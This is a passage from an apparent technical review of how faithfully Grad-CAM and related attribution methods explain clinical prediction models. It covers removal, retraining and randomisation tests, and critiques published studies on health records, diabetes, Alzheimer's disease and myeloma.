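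The network had no such patients in its training data, so training didn't constrain its gradients there, yet they count as much as any others in the attribution. Checking completeness can't reveal the problem, because, as Sarpong and Commey show, every smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same total and only its division among the variables changes. Using real patients as baselines makes both endpoints realistic but not the points between them. Curved paths can avoid some of these regions, although a path that adapts to the model may treat two interchangeable variables differently. A simpler precaution is to choose a baseline close to the patient, such as a similar patient without the disease, so that the line is less likely to stray from the data.

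## Tests of whether an attribution matches what the model uses

An attribution method returns a feature ranking for any network, even if the ranking is wrong. To test a method, researchers change the patient's values, the training data or the network's weights and check whether the attribution fits the effect of the change. The results don't depend on whether a clinician finds the ranking convincing, so these tests can measure faithfulness separately from plausibility. Most were developed for images and text, and some are much harder to carry out on tabular patient data.

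### Removing the top-ranked variables

If a model relies on the variables at the top of a ranking, its prediction should change when someone removes them. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, introduced two scores that use this idea. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted outcome for patient x, and let T be the set of highest-ranked variables. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T),

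sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone).

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The three-variable network used earlier to illustrate Grad-CAM has activations of 2, 1 and 4 for lactate, age and glucose, weights of 3, 0 and −1, and a score of 2. Removing a variable here means setting its activation to zero. The table uses the raw score in the two formulas to keep the arithmetic simple.

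| | Glucose (Grad-CAM's first choice) | Lactate (HiResCAM's first choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Score after removing it | 6 | −4 |
| Comprehensiveness | −4 | 6 |
| Score after keeping only this variable | −4 | 6 |
| Sufficiency | 6 | −4 |

If the score is the log-odds of death, removing glucose raises the risk from 88% to 99.8%, and removing lactate lowers it to 2%. Removing one of the three variables at random would give an average comprehensiveness of 0.67, so Grad-CAM's first choice does worse than chance. Comparison with a random ranking is necessary because, in a real model, removing almost any variable may lower the prediction. Fan and colleagues include a random ranking when they apply the two scores to hospital records.

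Researchers usually repeat the test for the top 10% of variables, the top 20% and so on, and average the results. For images, the most common versions are deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better), which measure how the model's prediction changes as pixels are removed or restored in order of importance.

Protective variables can make a correct ranking do worse on all these measures. Glucose lowers the model's output by 4, so a correct ranking by absolute size puts it second, after lactate. But removing both variables gives an output of 0 and a comprehensiveness of only 2, compared with 6 for removing lactate alone. A risk model therefore needs separate tests for variables that raise the risk and those that lower it, or a test that counts changes in both directions.

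The scores also depend on the model's confidence. According to *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), comprehensiveness cannot exceed the original probability. If a test tracks the risk of death, no ranking can score above 0.23 for a patient whose predicted risk is 23%, or above 0.90 for a patient at 90%. The paper also presents an algorithm that improves both scores by manipulating the model's confidence, without changing the original predictions or explanations.

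The original evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful also came from a removal test. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254 between Grad-CAM's scores and the effect of covering each patch. Three rival methods scored 0.168 to 0.220. These results support their conclusion that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the alternatives, but its scores leave most of the ranking of patches by effect unexplained.

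In the Grad-CAM paper, heatmaps suggested that a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This improvement is consistent with the heatmaps, but counting the training images could have prompted the same correction, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

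### Choosing what to put in the gap

Most networks cannot run with a missing input, so removing a variable means replacing its value. In a patient table, zero is the obvious replacement, but it is as ambiguous as a zero baseline. It can mean a normal result, an impossible one or the absence of a disease, and in some datasets it marks a test that nobody ordered.

When two variables are correlated, removing one can leave the output unchanged even if the model uses both. Suppose a network outputs the larger of standardized creatinine and standardized urea, and a patient is 2 standard deviations above the average on both. Replacing either value with the average leaves the output at 2, so each variable seems unimportant, although replacing both lowers the output to 0.

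Removing a feature can also create a patient unlike any in the training data, as the straight path of integrated gradients can. In a patient with kidney failure, for example, replacing only creatinine with a normal value leaves the filtration rate very low. The prediction may then change a lot because this combination is unusual, even if the network relies little on creatinine for real patients.

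The alternatives to zero each test something different.

| Replacement | Effect measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort average or median | Having an unusual result | No effect for patients already at the average |
| Missing-value code | Having the test at all | Mixes the result with the decision to order it |
| Values from many random patients | Knowing this patient's result | Creates impossible combinations |
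| Values predicted from the patient's other results | What the result adds to the others | Needs a second model, which may be wrong |
| The patient's measurements shortly before or after | What this reading adds to the trend | Hardly changes variables that move slowly |

The choice of replacement can reverse the order of the methods being compared. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) scored explanations of time-series models with two replacements, one that generated realistic signals and one that did not. The score was the rank correlation between a region's importance and the model's response to its removal. On simulated signals, integrated gradients scored 0.568 with the unrealistic replacement, the best of all the methods, but −0.288 with the realistic one. Their own method scored −0.184 with the unrealistic replacement and 0.872 with the realistic one, but it builds its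 explanations with the same signal generator used for the realistic replacement, which favours it in that test. On real electrocardiograms, the two methods were close with the unrealistic replacement (0.426 and 0.374), but integrated gradients scored much lower with the realistic one (0.518 against 0.828). Menadjiev and colleagues also found that the generator's uncertainty was poorly calibrated, so a realistic replacement does not guarantee a fair test.

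Faithfulness scores on medical images also depend on how inputs are removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heatmaps for a transformer that classified breast MRI scans. When patches were blacked out, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.347, barely better than 0.355 for a random order. When the patches were hidden from the transformer's attention calculation instead, the same heatmaps scored 0.336, against 0.512 for the random order. HiResCAM, whose guarantee doesn't extend to this network, did worse than Grad-CAM with either method. A transformer that treats each clinical variable as a token allows a similar kind of removal, but a convolutional network on a grid needs a replacement value.

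The two scores can disagree even when the replacement method is the same. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) used neighbouring measurements to fill the gaps in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. For one mortality model, integrated gradients had an average comprehensiveness of 0.086, far above the random ranking's 0.001. But when only the top-ranked 10% of values remained, its sufficiency was 0.164, worse than the random ranking's 0.056. One possible reason is that randomly chosen values are scattered across the record, so the replacement method can reconstruct more of the record from them.

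### Removing variables and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which avoids testing a network on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers replace the highest-ranked variables with an uninformative value throughout the dataset, train a new network on the modified data, and repeat with larger fractions of the variables removed. A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. The benchmark used five trained networks for each method and fraction because training involves chance.

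Retraining changes what the test measures. As *GANMEX* (2020) notes, the score comes from a series of new models, so it mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Suppose a network uses creatinine and ignores urea, and an attribution correctly ranks creatinine first. A network retrained without creatinine learns to use urea, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct ranking looks wrong. The 2018 benchmark paper acknowledges that when variables are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

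When a test removes each patient's highest-ranked variables from a table and retrains the network, the pattern of missing values can itself help predict the outcome. For example, lactate might be removed mainly from the records of the sickest patients, and the retrained network could learn that a missing lactate indicates high risk. Removing the same variables from every patient prevents this, but it tests only the global ranking.

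Grad-CAM has done well on ROAR, perhaps because its heatmaps are smooth rather than because they are faithful. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), networks retrained on small photographs kept their accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order ranked by integrated gradients, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that smoothness helped, and when they smoothed a competing method's heatmaps, that method performed about as well as Grad-CAM. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions. Blurring makes sense for pixels, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, but in a patient table it moves importance from creatinine to whichever variable is in the next column.

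### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compares the attributions before and after. The second trains a network on shuffled outcomes until it has memorised them, with over 95% training accuracy, and compares its attributions with those of one trained on the correct outcomes. If an attribution stays the same in these tests, it cannot explain what the network learned.

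Grad-CAM passed both tests on image networks. Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens the heatmap by multiplying it by a modified input gradient, failed because its maps hardly changed. Newer image studies mostly agree with the result for Grad-CAM. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final classifier of a network for brain scans, the rank correlation between old and new maps was 0.33 for Grad-CAM, 0.68 for its variant Grad-CAM++ and 1.00 for Eigen-CAM, which ignores the gradients. *X-Beat* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.038 between Grad-CAM maps from trained and random models for images of electrocardiograms.

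Passing the test shows that the attribution depends on the weights, but not that it depends on them correctly. A perfect attribution with the sign of every score reversed would also pass. The outcome can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images in which a known object determined the label. On those images, guided backpropagation, the modified gradient that made Guided Grad-CAM fail, also passed.

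For methods that multiply a gradient by the input, the result of a randomisation test can depend on whether variables are ranked by signed or absolute attribution. Adebayo and colleagues found that randomising the top layers soon brought the signed rank correlation for integrated gradients close to zero, while the correlation of absolute values stayed high. The input is the same before and after randomisation, and it is a factor in both attributions. Suppose a patient has standardised values of 3 and 1 for two variables, and a linear model's weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The variable with the value of 3 gets the larger absolute attribution in about 80% of such models. A study that ranks variables by absolute attribution should therefore report how much the ranking changes when the model's weights are randomised.

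The result of a randomisation test also depends on which layers are randomised. In the model of disseminated intravascular coagulation, Grad-CAM's ranking depends only on the activations of one feature map. Randomising only the layers after that map would either leave the ranking unchanged or blank the heatmap, so Grad-CAM would fail the test. Randomising the whole network would also change the activations, so Grad-CAM could pass.

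### Patients whose outcome follows a known rule

Another approach is to calculate each patient's outcome from a known formula, such as a risk that depends on creatinine and, only in diabetics, on glucose. The experimenter then trains a network on these outcomes and compares its attributions with the formula. Koenen and Wright simulated data this way, but their variables were independent. Keeping real patients' rows and simulating only the outcomes would preserve the correlations and missing values of clinical data.

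However, the formula describes the data, and the network may have learned something else. If urea closely tracks creatinine, the network may use urea even though the formula doesn't contain it. A faithful attribution would then rank urea highly, and the comparison would count this as an error. The network can be accurate whether or not it uses urea, so the experimenter also has to change urea alone and see whether the prediction changes.

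Agreement with medical knowledge cannot replace a faithfulness score as a test of an attribution. Menadjiev and colleagues explained a model that detects thickened heart muscle from an electrocardiogram and the patient's age and sex. When only parts of the signal could receive credit, the part that cardiologists would expect ranked first in 57.5% of 40 cases. Allowing age and sex to receive credit too lowered this to 32.5%, because age often ranked first, but hardly changed the faithfulness score (0.598 before, 0.597 after). Judged by medical expectation, the explanation that showed the model's reliance on age would have looked worse.

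Disconnecting a variable gives more certainty. Taimeskhanov and colleagues did this for part of an image, and the equivalent for a table is to multiply one column by zero inside the network before training. The network then cannot use that variable, so any importance the saliency method assigns to it is an error. A heatmap on a grid could easily fail this test, because neighbouring columns also contribute to the value at the disconnected column's position. A method that passes could still rank the other variables in the wrong order.

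### Agreement between retrained models

Training the same network several times from different random weights usually produces models of similar accuracy. If lactate ranks first in one model and ninth in another, a hospital cannot treat either ranking as a fact about its patients. Panboonyuen (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, defines a consistency score as the overlap between Grad-CAM maps from repeated training runs, but judges the maps of ten lung scans by eye. For tabular data, one could compute the rank correlation between runs or count the variables that two top-ten lists share.

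Attributions can differ between two networks and still be faithful to each. The two networks described earlier made identical predictions but combined creatinine and urea differently, so each needed its own feature ranking. Running a removal test on each network would help show whether the disagreement comes from differences between the models or from an unreliable attribution method.

Agreement between attributions across training runs is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an attribution that ignored the networks would agree perfectly. For example, a ranking based only on pixel brightness would be the same after every run.

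### Why success on images does not settle the matter

Grad-CAM passes some image tests. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), it scored 0.081 on deletion and 0.888 on insertion for photographs of hand signs, clearly better than a random order.

Grad-CAM did much worse on defect maps of semiconductor wafers in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026). For one convolutional network, it highlighted almost the same corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. For a second network with the same balanced accuracy (90.1%), it usually highlighted a different region. The rank correlations between the heatmaps and the defects were only 0.04 and 0.02. On the first network, Grad-CAM's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.486, compared with 0.091 for RISE, a slower method that hides random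 parts of the image and records the effect. On photographs of manufactured goods, however, Grad-CAM scored 0.413 and RISE 0.886. Success on one kind of image therefore doesn't guarantee success on another, let alone on tabular data.

The fixed highlight is a particular concern for clinical rankings. Objects move around in photographs, so a heatmap that always marks the same corner soon looks suspicious. But each position in a patient table holds the same variable for everyone, so the same fault would look like a consistent finding that, say, lactate is the most important predictor. Jia and colleagues found that the wafer heatmaps barely tracked the defects, yet were very stable under small rotations (average similarity 0.83) and added noise (0.89).

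Small errors of position also matter more in a table, where a heatmap that is off by one column highlights the wrong variable. A heatmap over a photograph can be off by a few pixels and still mark the same object, so deleting the marked pixels still lowers the score. Many image networks also have the global average pooling that makes Grad-CAM's averaging step harmless, but a network for patient tables may not.

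### Reordering the columns

In a single grid layout, each variable always has the same position, so no amount of patient data can separate the effect of the variable from the effect of its position. A test has to change the layout to separate them.

1. Put the columns in several random orders.
2. Train several networks on each order and keep those that reach about the same accuracy on the same test patients.
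3. Calculate the average importance of every variable in every network.
4. Compare networks with the same order to see how much the rankings vary by chance.
5. Compare networks with different orders to see whether importance stays with the variable or with the position.

With three variables, the two extreme results would look like this.

| Column order | First, if importance follows the variable | First, if importance follows the position |
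|---|---|---|
| Lactate, age, glucose | Lactate | Age |
| Glucose, lactate, age | Lactate | Lactate |
| Age, glucose, lactate | Lactate | Glucose |

A study that used only the second order would get the same ranking either way. Real results would probably fall between the extremes, and with enough orders an analyst could estimate how much of the importance comes from the variable and how much from its position.

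Networks trained on different column orders can be equally accurate but use the variables differently, because a narrow filter combines neighbouring columns more easily. Comparing their heatmaps therefore also requires a removal test on the same networks. If removing a variable has the same effect in every order but Grad-CAM's importance scores follow column position, the heatmap is wrong. If both the removal effects and the scores change with the order, the order has probably changed how the model uses the variables, and even a faithful ranking would apply only to that order.

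Some of the layout studies described earlier came close to this test. Bazgir et al. and Singla et al. varied the layout but compared only predictive performance. *DeepFeature* came closest because it compared the genes selected under different layouts. But those layouts also changed which genes were neighbours or shared a pixel, and without repeated training on each layout, the comparison cannot separate the effect of position from ordinary variation between networks.

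## What clinical studies that used Grad-CAM on records have shown

Clinical studies that apply Grad-CAM to health records mostly support its results by comparing them with known risk factors. Few measure anything about the explanations themselves. *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* (Hancox, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. Its network uses primary care records to predict whether a patient will need a hip replacement within five years. The cohort included 5,243 patients who had a hip replacement in that period and 5,243 who did not.

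### A graph of codes and visits

Each record enters the network as a graph whose nodes are clinical codes, such as a diagnosis of osteoarthritis or a prescription for a painkiller. The edges link codes from one visit to the next and store the time between those visits. A filter covers a few consecutive visits and slides along the record, so each feature map has one number per window of visits. Grad-CAM can therefore mark a window as important but can't pick out a code within it.

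To get a score for each visit, Hancox and colleagues spread the score of each window equally over its visits:

score of a visit = (1/d) × sum of the scores of all windows that contain it,

where d is the number of visits in a window. Suppose a patient has five visits and the filter covers three, which gives three overlapping windows.

| Visit | Only the last window scores 0.9 | All three windows score 0.9 |
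|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 (most recent) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the network responded only to a prescription at the fifth visit, the third and fourth visits would still get the same score as the fifth. When all windows score the same, the middle visit gets three times the score of the most recent one because more windows contain it.

The study compared the original Grad-CAM with three alternatives. Grad-CAM (abs) takes the absolute value of the weighted sum instead of setting negative values to zero, so a visit that lowers the risk looks the same as one that raises it. Fm-act drops the gradients and uses only the feature maps, taking their mean, their median or the single map whose activation differs most between patients with and without a hip replacement. Edge-act multiplies the filter weights by the patient's graph to score each edge,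 so it can identify pairs of codes. Fm-act and edge-act do not use the layers after the convolution, so they can show that a filter responded to a pattern but not whether that response affected the prediction.

### Three scores and no removal test

Hancox and colleagues computed three scores for 10,486 patient graphs and treated higher values as better. These are the averages for five of the eight versions they tested.

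| Method | Sensitivity | Change after randomisation | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, original | 4.59 | 4.40 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM (abs) | 5.80 | 2.16 | 0.00 |
| Fm-act, single map | 6.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Edge-act, single filter | 23.78 | 15.89 | 0.51 |
| Edge-act, median filter | 23.64 | 4.40 | 0.55 |

Edge-act seems far more sensitive than the others, but the gap between 24 and 6 may come entirely from differences in how the methods were tested. For Grad-CAM and fm-act, the researchers added a random code to a random visit and measured how much that visit's score changed. For edge-act, they replaced a code and measured the change in the edge leading to it. Replacing a code moves the edge to another cell of the graph, where edge-act multiplies it by a different filter weight, so a large change is likely. Adding a code leaves the rest of the visit in place.

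High sensitivity isn't necessarily good either. If the network doesn't use the added code, its prediction stays the same, and a faithful explanation should hardly change. The study didn't compare the change in the explanation with the change in the prediction.

For the randomisation score, Hancox and colleagues added noise to the trained weights and measured how much each heatmap changed. The single-map version of fm-act practically failed this test, with a score of 0.03. The differences among the other methods are harder to interpret because the heatmaps express influence as percentages, and a map that puts most of its influence on a few edges can change more than one that spreads it evenly. Hancox and colleagues also caution that the score depends on the type and amount of noise.

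Sparsity is the share of visits or edges with a score of zero. The researchers prefer a high value because it makes long records easier to read. For the original Grad-CAM, however, sparsity averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.43, which suggests a problem. The standard deviation of a fraction with that mean can't exceed 0.46, and it reaches that limit only if every patient's value is 0 or 1. Grad-CAM therefore probably gave about three in ten patients a blank or nearly blank map, and most of the others a map with almost no zeros. The blank maps may belong to low-risk patients whose weighted sums are all negative, because Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero.

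None of these scores measures whether removing the highlighted visits changes the prediction. Hancox and colleagues list as a limitation that their methods are "not falsifiable without human interpretation". A clinician is needed to judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, but not to run a removal test on the top-ranked visits. The main difficulty with that test would be deciding how to handle the time gap that a deleted visit leaves.

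Hancox and colleagues also looked for patterns across patients, using the median version of edge-act. They found 13,383 groups of connected codes, 79% of which occurred only once. The most frequent group among high-risk patients was a non-opioid painkiller followed by an anti-inflammatory drug, and they conclude that prescriptions strongly influence the predictions. But they counted every edge with an influence above zero, however small, so a sequence that is common in primary care would appear often in this count even if the network gave it little weight.

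### Seven clinicians and their favourite

Seven clinicians then looked at the explanations for five patients and voted on which method was easiest to interpret. Fm-act got 15 of the 35 votes and Grad-CAM (abs) got one. The example graphs in the paper use the single-map version of fm-act, whose heatmaps barely changed when the network's weights changed. If the clinicians saw the same version, they voted most often for the method that depended least on the trained network.

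Three of the seven participants felt that the graphs moderately or greatly supported their understanding of the model's decisions, and three felt that the graphs supported it slightly. For clinical decisions, two found the graphs useful, two found them somewhat useless and three were neutral. Satisfaction fell as the records got longer, and participants described the layout as too crowded for a primary care appointment. With seven participants and no statistical tests, these results are better evidence about the design of the display than about the merits of the methods.

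### Rankings that match known risk factors

In an early study, *Survival time prediction by integrating cox proportional hazards network and distribution function network*, Baek, Yang and colleagues (2021) predicted survival from four datasets: 422 patients with lung cancer, 1,698 with breast cancer, 424 with a rare liver disease, and a public heart disease dataset. Each had between 7 and 15 variables. They averaged what they call 1D Grad-CAM over the patients and found that the variables that mattered included tumour size, lymph node involvement and metastasis in lung cancer, and sex and chest pain in heart disease.

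Baek and colleagues don't name the layer they applied Grad-CAM to, and their architecture tables list four layers per network, none of them convolutional. In a fully connected layer, every unit draws on all the variables, so no unit corresponds to a single variable. If they treated the input itself as the feature map, Grad-CAM would have multiplied all of a patient's values by the same number, and the ranking would mostly reflect how large the values were.

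The lung cancer result shows that a network can rank variables sensibly even when it can hardly predict survival. Its predictions had a concordance correlation with actual survival of only 0.073, where 1 is perfect agreement. Other results looked wrong. Disease stage came last for the liver disease, and the top variable for breast cancer, breast surgery, isn't among the 15 inputs that the paper lists. Baek and colleagues report both without comment. They didn't test the maps, though they observe that patients with similar survival times tended to have similar maps, except in the lung cancer data.

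*Predicting seizure episodes and high-risk events in autism through adverse behavioral patterns* has a much clearer set-up. Staff at a residential centre in New York State recorded the behaviour of 353 people with profound autism over nine years. The network's input is a grid of eight kinds of behaviour over the previous 7 or 14 days, where each cell shows only whether the behaviour occurred. The network predicts whether a dangerous event will happen the next day, using two convolutional layers with pooling, followed by a fully connected layer. With 14 days of data, its average accuracy was 70.5% for seizures, which the centre had recorded for 55 residents, and 85.7% for running away.

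Grad-CAM on the first convolutional layer highlighted disruptive behaviour, such as screaming or throwing objects, for every outcome. The researchers conclude that milder behaviours precede dangerous ones, and they cite earlier findings that autistic people with seizures are more irritable and hyperactive than those without. They also ran a permutation test, shuffling the outcomes 10,000 times for each person and comparing the resulting accuracies with the real one. The network did significantly better than chance for 51 of the 55 people with seizures, which is good evidence for its predictions but doesn't show whether the heatmaps reflect how it made them.

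Disruptive behaviour could also lead the average simply because it is common. Activations in a first layer depend directly on the input, so a behaviour that staff record on most days will produce more of them than one they record once a month. Disruptive behaviour is a broad category and may be among those recorded most often. Clearing its row and running the network again would show how much the predictions depend on it. This matters because the centre already uses the predictions every day to identify people who may need closer observation or a change in therapy.

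### Glucose, BMI and age

Rathod and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network for the Pima diabetes data, and glucose, BMI and age scored high. They conclude that the network correctly identifies the most significant markers of the disease. However, the 17 columns they derived from the original variables overlap heavily. Six contain glucose and five contain BMI, in forms such as glucose squared, BMI times age and a BMI category.

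Some of these columns duplicate others. Glucose times BMI appears both as is and divided by 1,000. Glucose times insulin appears both as is and divided by 405, which gives an index of insulin resistance. Standardisation removes these constants, so each pair becomes identical if the software computes both columns from the same values. The paper doesn't list the columns that remained after selection, which could differ between splits of the data. A high score at "glucose" could therefore belong to one of several columns that carry the same information, and the comparison may omit the others' scores.

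The network has two convolutional layers, followed by an attention module and global average pooling. The pooling could make Grad-CAM's averaging step harmless, but the attention module may treat positions differently, and the paper doesn't specify which layer the maps come from.

The heatmap also covers only part of the model. The final prediction is

α × autoencoder prediction + (1 − α) × convolutional prediction,

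where the autoencoder is a network that compresses the patient's values before classifying them. Grad-CAM explains the convolutional part. Rathod and colleagues reason that the autoencoder's compressed features can't be attributed directly to the inputs, but integrated gradients could follow them back to the inputs through the encoder. They don't report the final value of α for the diabetes model, so readers can't tell how much of the prediction the map leaves out. The two versions performed almost identically, with an AUC of 0.8451 for the combination and 0.8447 for the convolutional network alone.

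Applying a second explanation method to the diabetes model might have helped. The study used SHAP, but on a different network for Parkinson's disease, so we don't know whether SHAP would also have ranked glucose, BMI and age highest in the diabetes model.

In *Early prediction of gestational diabetes mellitus using deep learning*, Cubillos, Monckeberg and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for a table turned into images. Their data covered 1,611 pregnancies at a hospital in Santiago, Chile, including 229 with gestational diabetes. They used a genetic algorithm, which improves a solution by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates, to search for the best position for each variable in the image. One of the resulting networks detected 92% of the cases with a specificity of 77%.

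Grad-CAM highlighted first-trimester fasting glucose and the number of previous births for positive predictions, and the mother's weight for negative ones. Cubillos and colleagues take this as support for the approach's validity. But high weight is a risk factor for gestational diabetes and low fasting glucose is reassuring, so a map that highlighted weight for positive predictions and glucose for negative ones would have been just as easy to accept.

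### A timeline of Alzheimer's disease

Rezaei, Mohammadikhaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease based on brain morphological changes*, used Grad-CAM to examine when a variable matters. They reduced 625 brain scans from 114 people to five measures: grey matter, white matter, cerebrospinal fluid, cortical thickness and white matter lesions. For each measure, they arranged a person's values in 28 three-month intervals and added the rate of change and a marker showing which intervals had a scan. The task was to classify each person as healthy, in one of three groups with mild cognitive impairment, or having Alzheimer's disease.

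The paper reports that cortical thickness and grey matter mattered early, while fluid volume and white matter lesions mattered later and in more advanced cases. This matches the usual account of the disease, in which the cortex thins before the fluid-filled ventricles expand. The paper argues that the match builds confidence that the network decides for "the right reasons (i.e., known disease markers) rather than spurious noise".

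A correct timeline would be more impressive than a correct list of risk factors because it is harder to get by luck, but the maps don't support the reported timeline well. In the detailed description of people with late mild cognitive impairment, white matter lesions are prominent in the first months and fluid volume has a moderate to high influence in months 1 to 10, both of which contradict the summary. For people with early impairment, the lesions become important around months 60 to 70. The time axis also starts at each person's first scan in the study, not at disease onset, so "early" means early in the follow-up.

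The maps can't rank the five measures against each other either, because the researchers trained a separate network for each measure and scaled each map to run from 0 to 1. Every measure can therefore reach the top of the scale, including white matter lesions, whose network had the lowest accuracy (88.8%, against 99.1% for grey matter). The maps are also too coarse to support a claim about months 1 to 5, because Grad-CAM used the last of two convolutional layers, where each position draws on eight intervals, or 24 months.

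The networks may also have learned to recognise short follow-up rather than the disease. Median follow-up was about 25 months for people with Alzheimer's and 67 to 84 months in the other groups. The marker for available scans indicates where each record ends, which could be enough to recognise many patients with Alzheimer's. Grad-CAM gives one value per period for all three inputs together, so it can't distinguish a change in the brain from a missing scan.

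The high accuracies also need caution because the same people may have been in both the training and test sets. All five accuracies are multiples of 1/107, which implies at least 107 test samples. The test set was 20% of the data, so there must have been about 535 samples or more, from only 114 people. The paper describes a split that balanced the diagnostic groups but does not mention keeping each person's samples together. If the same people were in both sets, a network could score well by recognising them.

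Of the studies in this group, only Rezaei and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, and they report that the maps became meaningless. They give no figures or examples, so it's hard to know how large the change was. They also found similar maps with a second type of network, but it used the same data, including the same missing scans.

### Preferring Grad-CAM to SHAP

In *Patient classification using single-cell RNA-sequencing data with deep learning convolutional neural networks* (2026), Oulas, Karathanasis and colleagues chose between two explanation methods by how well each agreed with biology. They measured gene activity in individual cells rather than clinical variables, but the procedure is the same as for a patient table. They used IGTD to turn each cell's gene values into a 30 × 30 image and trained a network to separate multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, from its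 symptom-free early stages. Among single cell types, B cells gave the best result, with an AUC of 0.92, but the network found only 57% of the seven symptomatic patients.

Oulas and colleagues then mapped the heatmaps back to genes. The 40 genes that Grad-CAM ranked highest often belonged to pathways for folding proteins and coping with stress inside the cell, which myeloma cells need because they produce huge amounts of antibody. SHAP's top genes included none of Grad-CAM's, and their pathways didn't match the main features of the disease. Oulas and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's interpretation is "far more relevant" to myeloma. They argue that Grad-CAM captures broad patterns, whereas SHAP produces noisy scores for single pixels when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

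They have one argument that doesn't rely on textbooks. They compared gene activity between cells that the network had assigned to the two disease stages, and the differences pointed to many of the same pathways as Grad-CAM. This links the explanation to the network's output, but it shows which genes differ between the two groups, and a few of those genes may be enough for the network to tell the groups apart.

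The comparison with SHAP also favours smooth heatmaps. IGTD puts genes with similar activity next to each other, and such genes often work in the same pathway. Grad-CAM highlights patches, so its top genes are likely to share a pathway wherever the patch is. SHAP can pick single genes from all over the image, so a pathway analysis could have found little in common among them even if they were exactly the genes the network used. Moving Grad-CAM's patches to random places and repeating the pathway analysis would show how much of the result comes from the layout. A random patch would probably match some pathway more often than it would match myeloma biology in particular.

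The gene names are uncertain. The software hadn't saved each gene's final position, so Oulas and colleagues reconstructed the positions from another file and acknowledge that this may not reproduce the exact arrangement. Removing each method's top 40 genes and measuring the change in the prediction would have tested the methods without relying on biology. But if the positions are wrong, that test would have to remove pixels without identifying the genes they represent.

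### What a match with medical knowledge is worth

Despite these examples, there are good reasons to check explanations against medical knowledge. If medicine is right about what predicts a disease, an accurate network will probably use many of the same variables, and a faithful method should find them. A method that ranked irrelevant variables first in many accurate models would be suspect. Absurd rankings can also expose mistakes, such as shuffled column names or a variable that reveals the outcome. Clinicians also have to decide whether to act on a prediction. Oh and colleagues, for example, suggest that their colorectal cancer heatmaps could aid decisions about individual patients, and a doctor can judge such a map only by comparing it with what they already know.

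How much a match adds depends on how often an unfaithful method would produce one too. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of faithfulness after the match = odds before × P(match if faithful) / P(match if unfaithful).

Researchers collected the eight Pima variables as plausible risk factors for diabetes, so almost any three would look reasonable at the top of a ranking. Suppose a method is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and its ranking would match expectations 90% of the time if faithful and 80% if unfaithful. A match then raises the probability that the method is faithful from 50% to only 53%. If clinicians had instead predicted a specific and unusual pattern that a faithful method would show 60% of the time and an unfaithful one 10%, a match would raise that probability to 86%.

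The numbers are invented, but they show why the choice of variables matters. When a table is full of established risk factors, a ranking can easily agree with clinical knowledge. In the VG-TIE study, even a ranking computed without the network put glucose first. Agreement is stronger evidence when the table also contains many variables that should be irrelevant, and when clinicians write down what they expect before they see the ranking. None of the studies above reports such a prediction. Without one, it is easy to find a reason for almost any variable afterwards, as with the two possible readings of weight and glucose in the pregnancy study.

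A mismatch is also ambiguous. One of the clinicians in the hip replacement survey questioned what hypertension had to do with needing a new hip. The explanation may have been wrong, or the network may really have used hypertension, perhaps because it indicates an older patient or one who sees a doctor often. Hancox and colleagues note that a model can be accurate without a plausible explanation. Removing the hypertension codes from the record and rerunning the network would show whether the prediction depended on them.

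## Benchmarks of gradient methods on health-record models

Removing the top-ranked variables and rerunning the network would have tested most of the clinical rankings above. Several research groups have run removal tests on health-record models, but they tested methods that score each recorded value, such as integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP. Their comparisons either omit Grad-CAM or report no result for it. Good results for integrated gradients do not apply to Grad-CAM, which scores positions in a feature map instead of the recorded values.

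### Which methods beat a random ranking

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues compared six attribution methods on MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Grad-CAM was not one of them. They trained three networks for each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. StageNet is a recurrent network, which reads a record step by step. The second network is a transformer, and the third, StageAttn, is StageNet with an added attention layer. The inputs were diagnosis codes and laboratory results, with the time between them. For each comparison, the researchers interpreted about 1,000 randomly chosen samples and scored every method by

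comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

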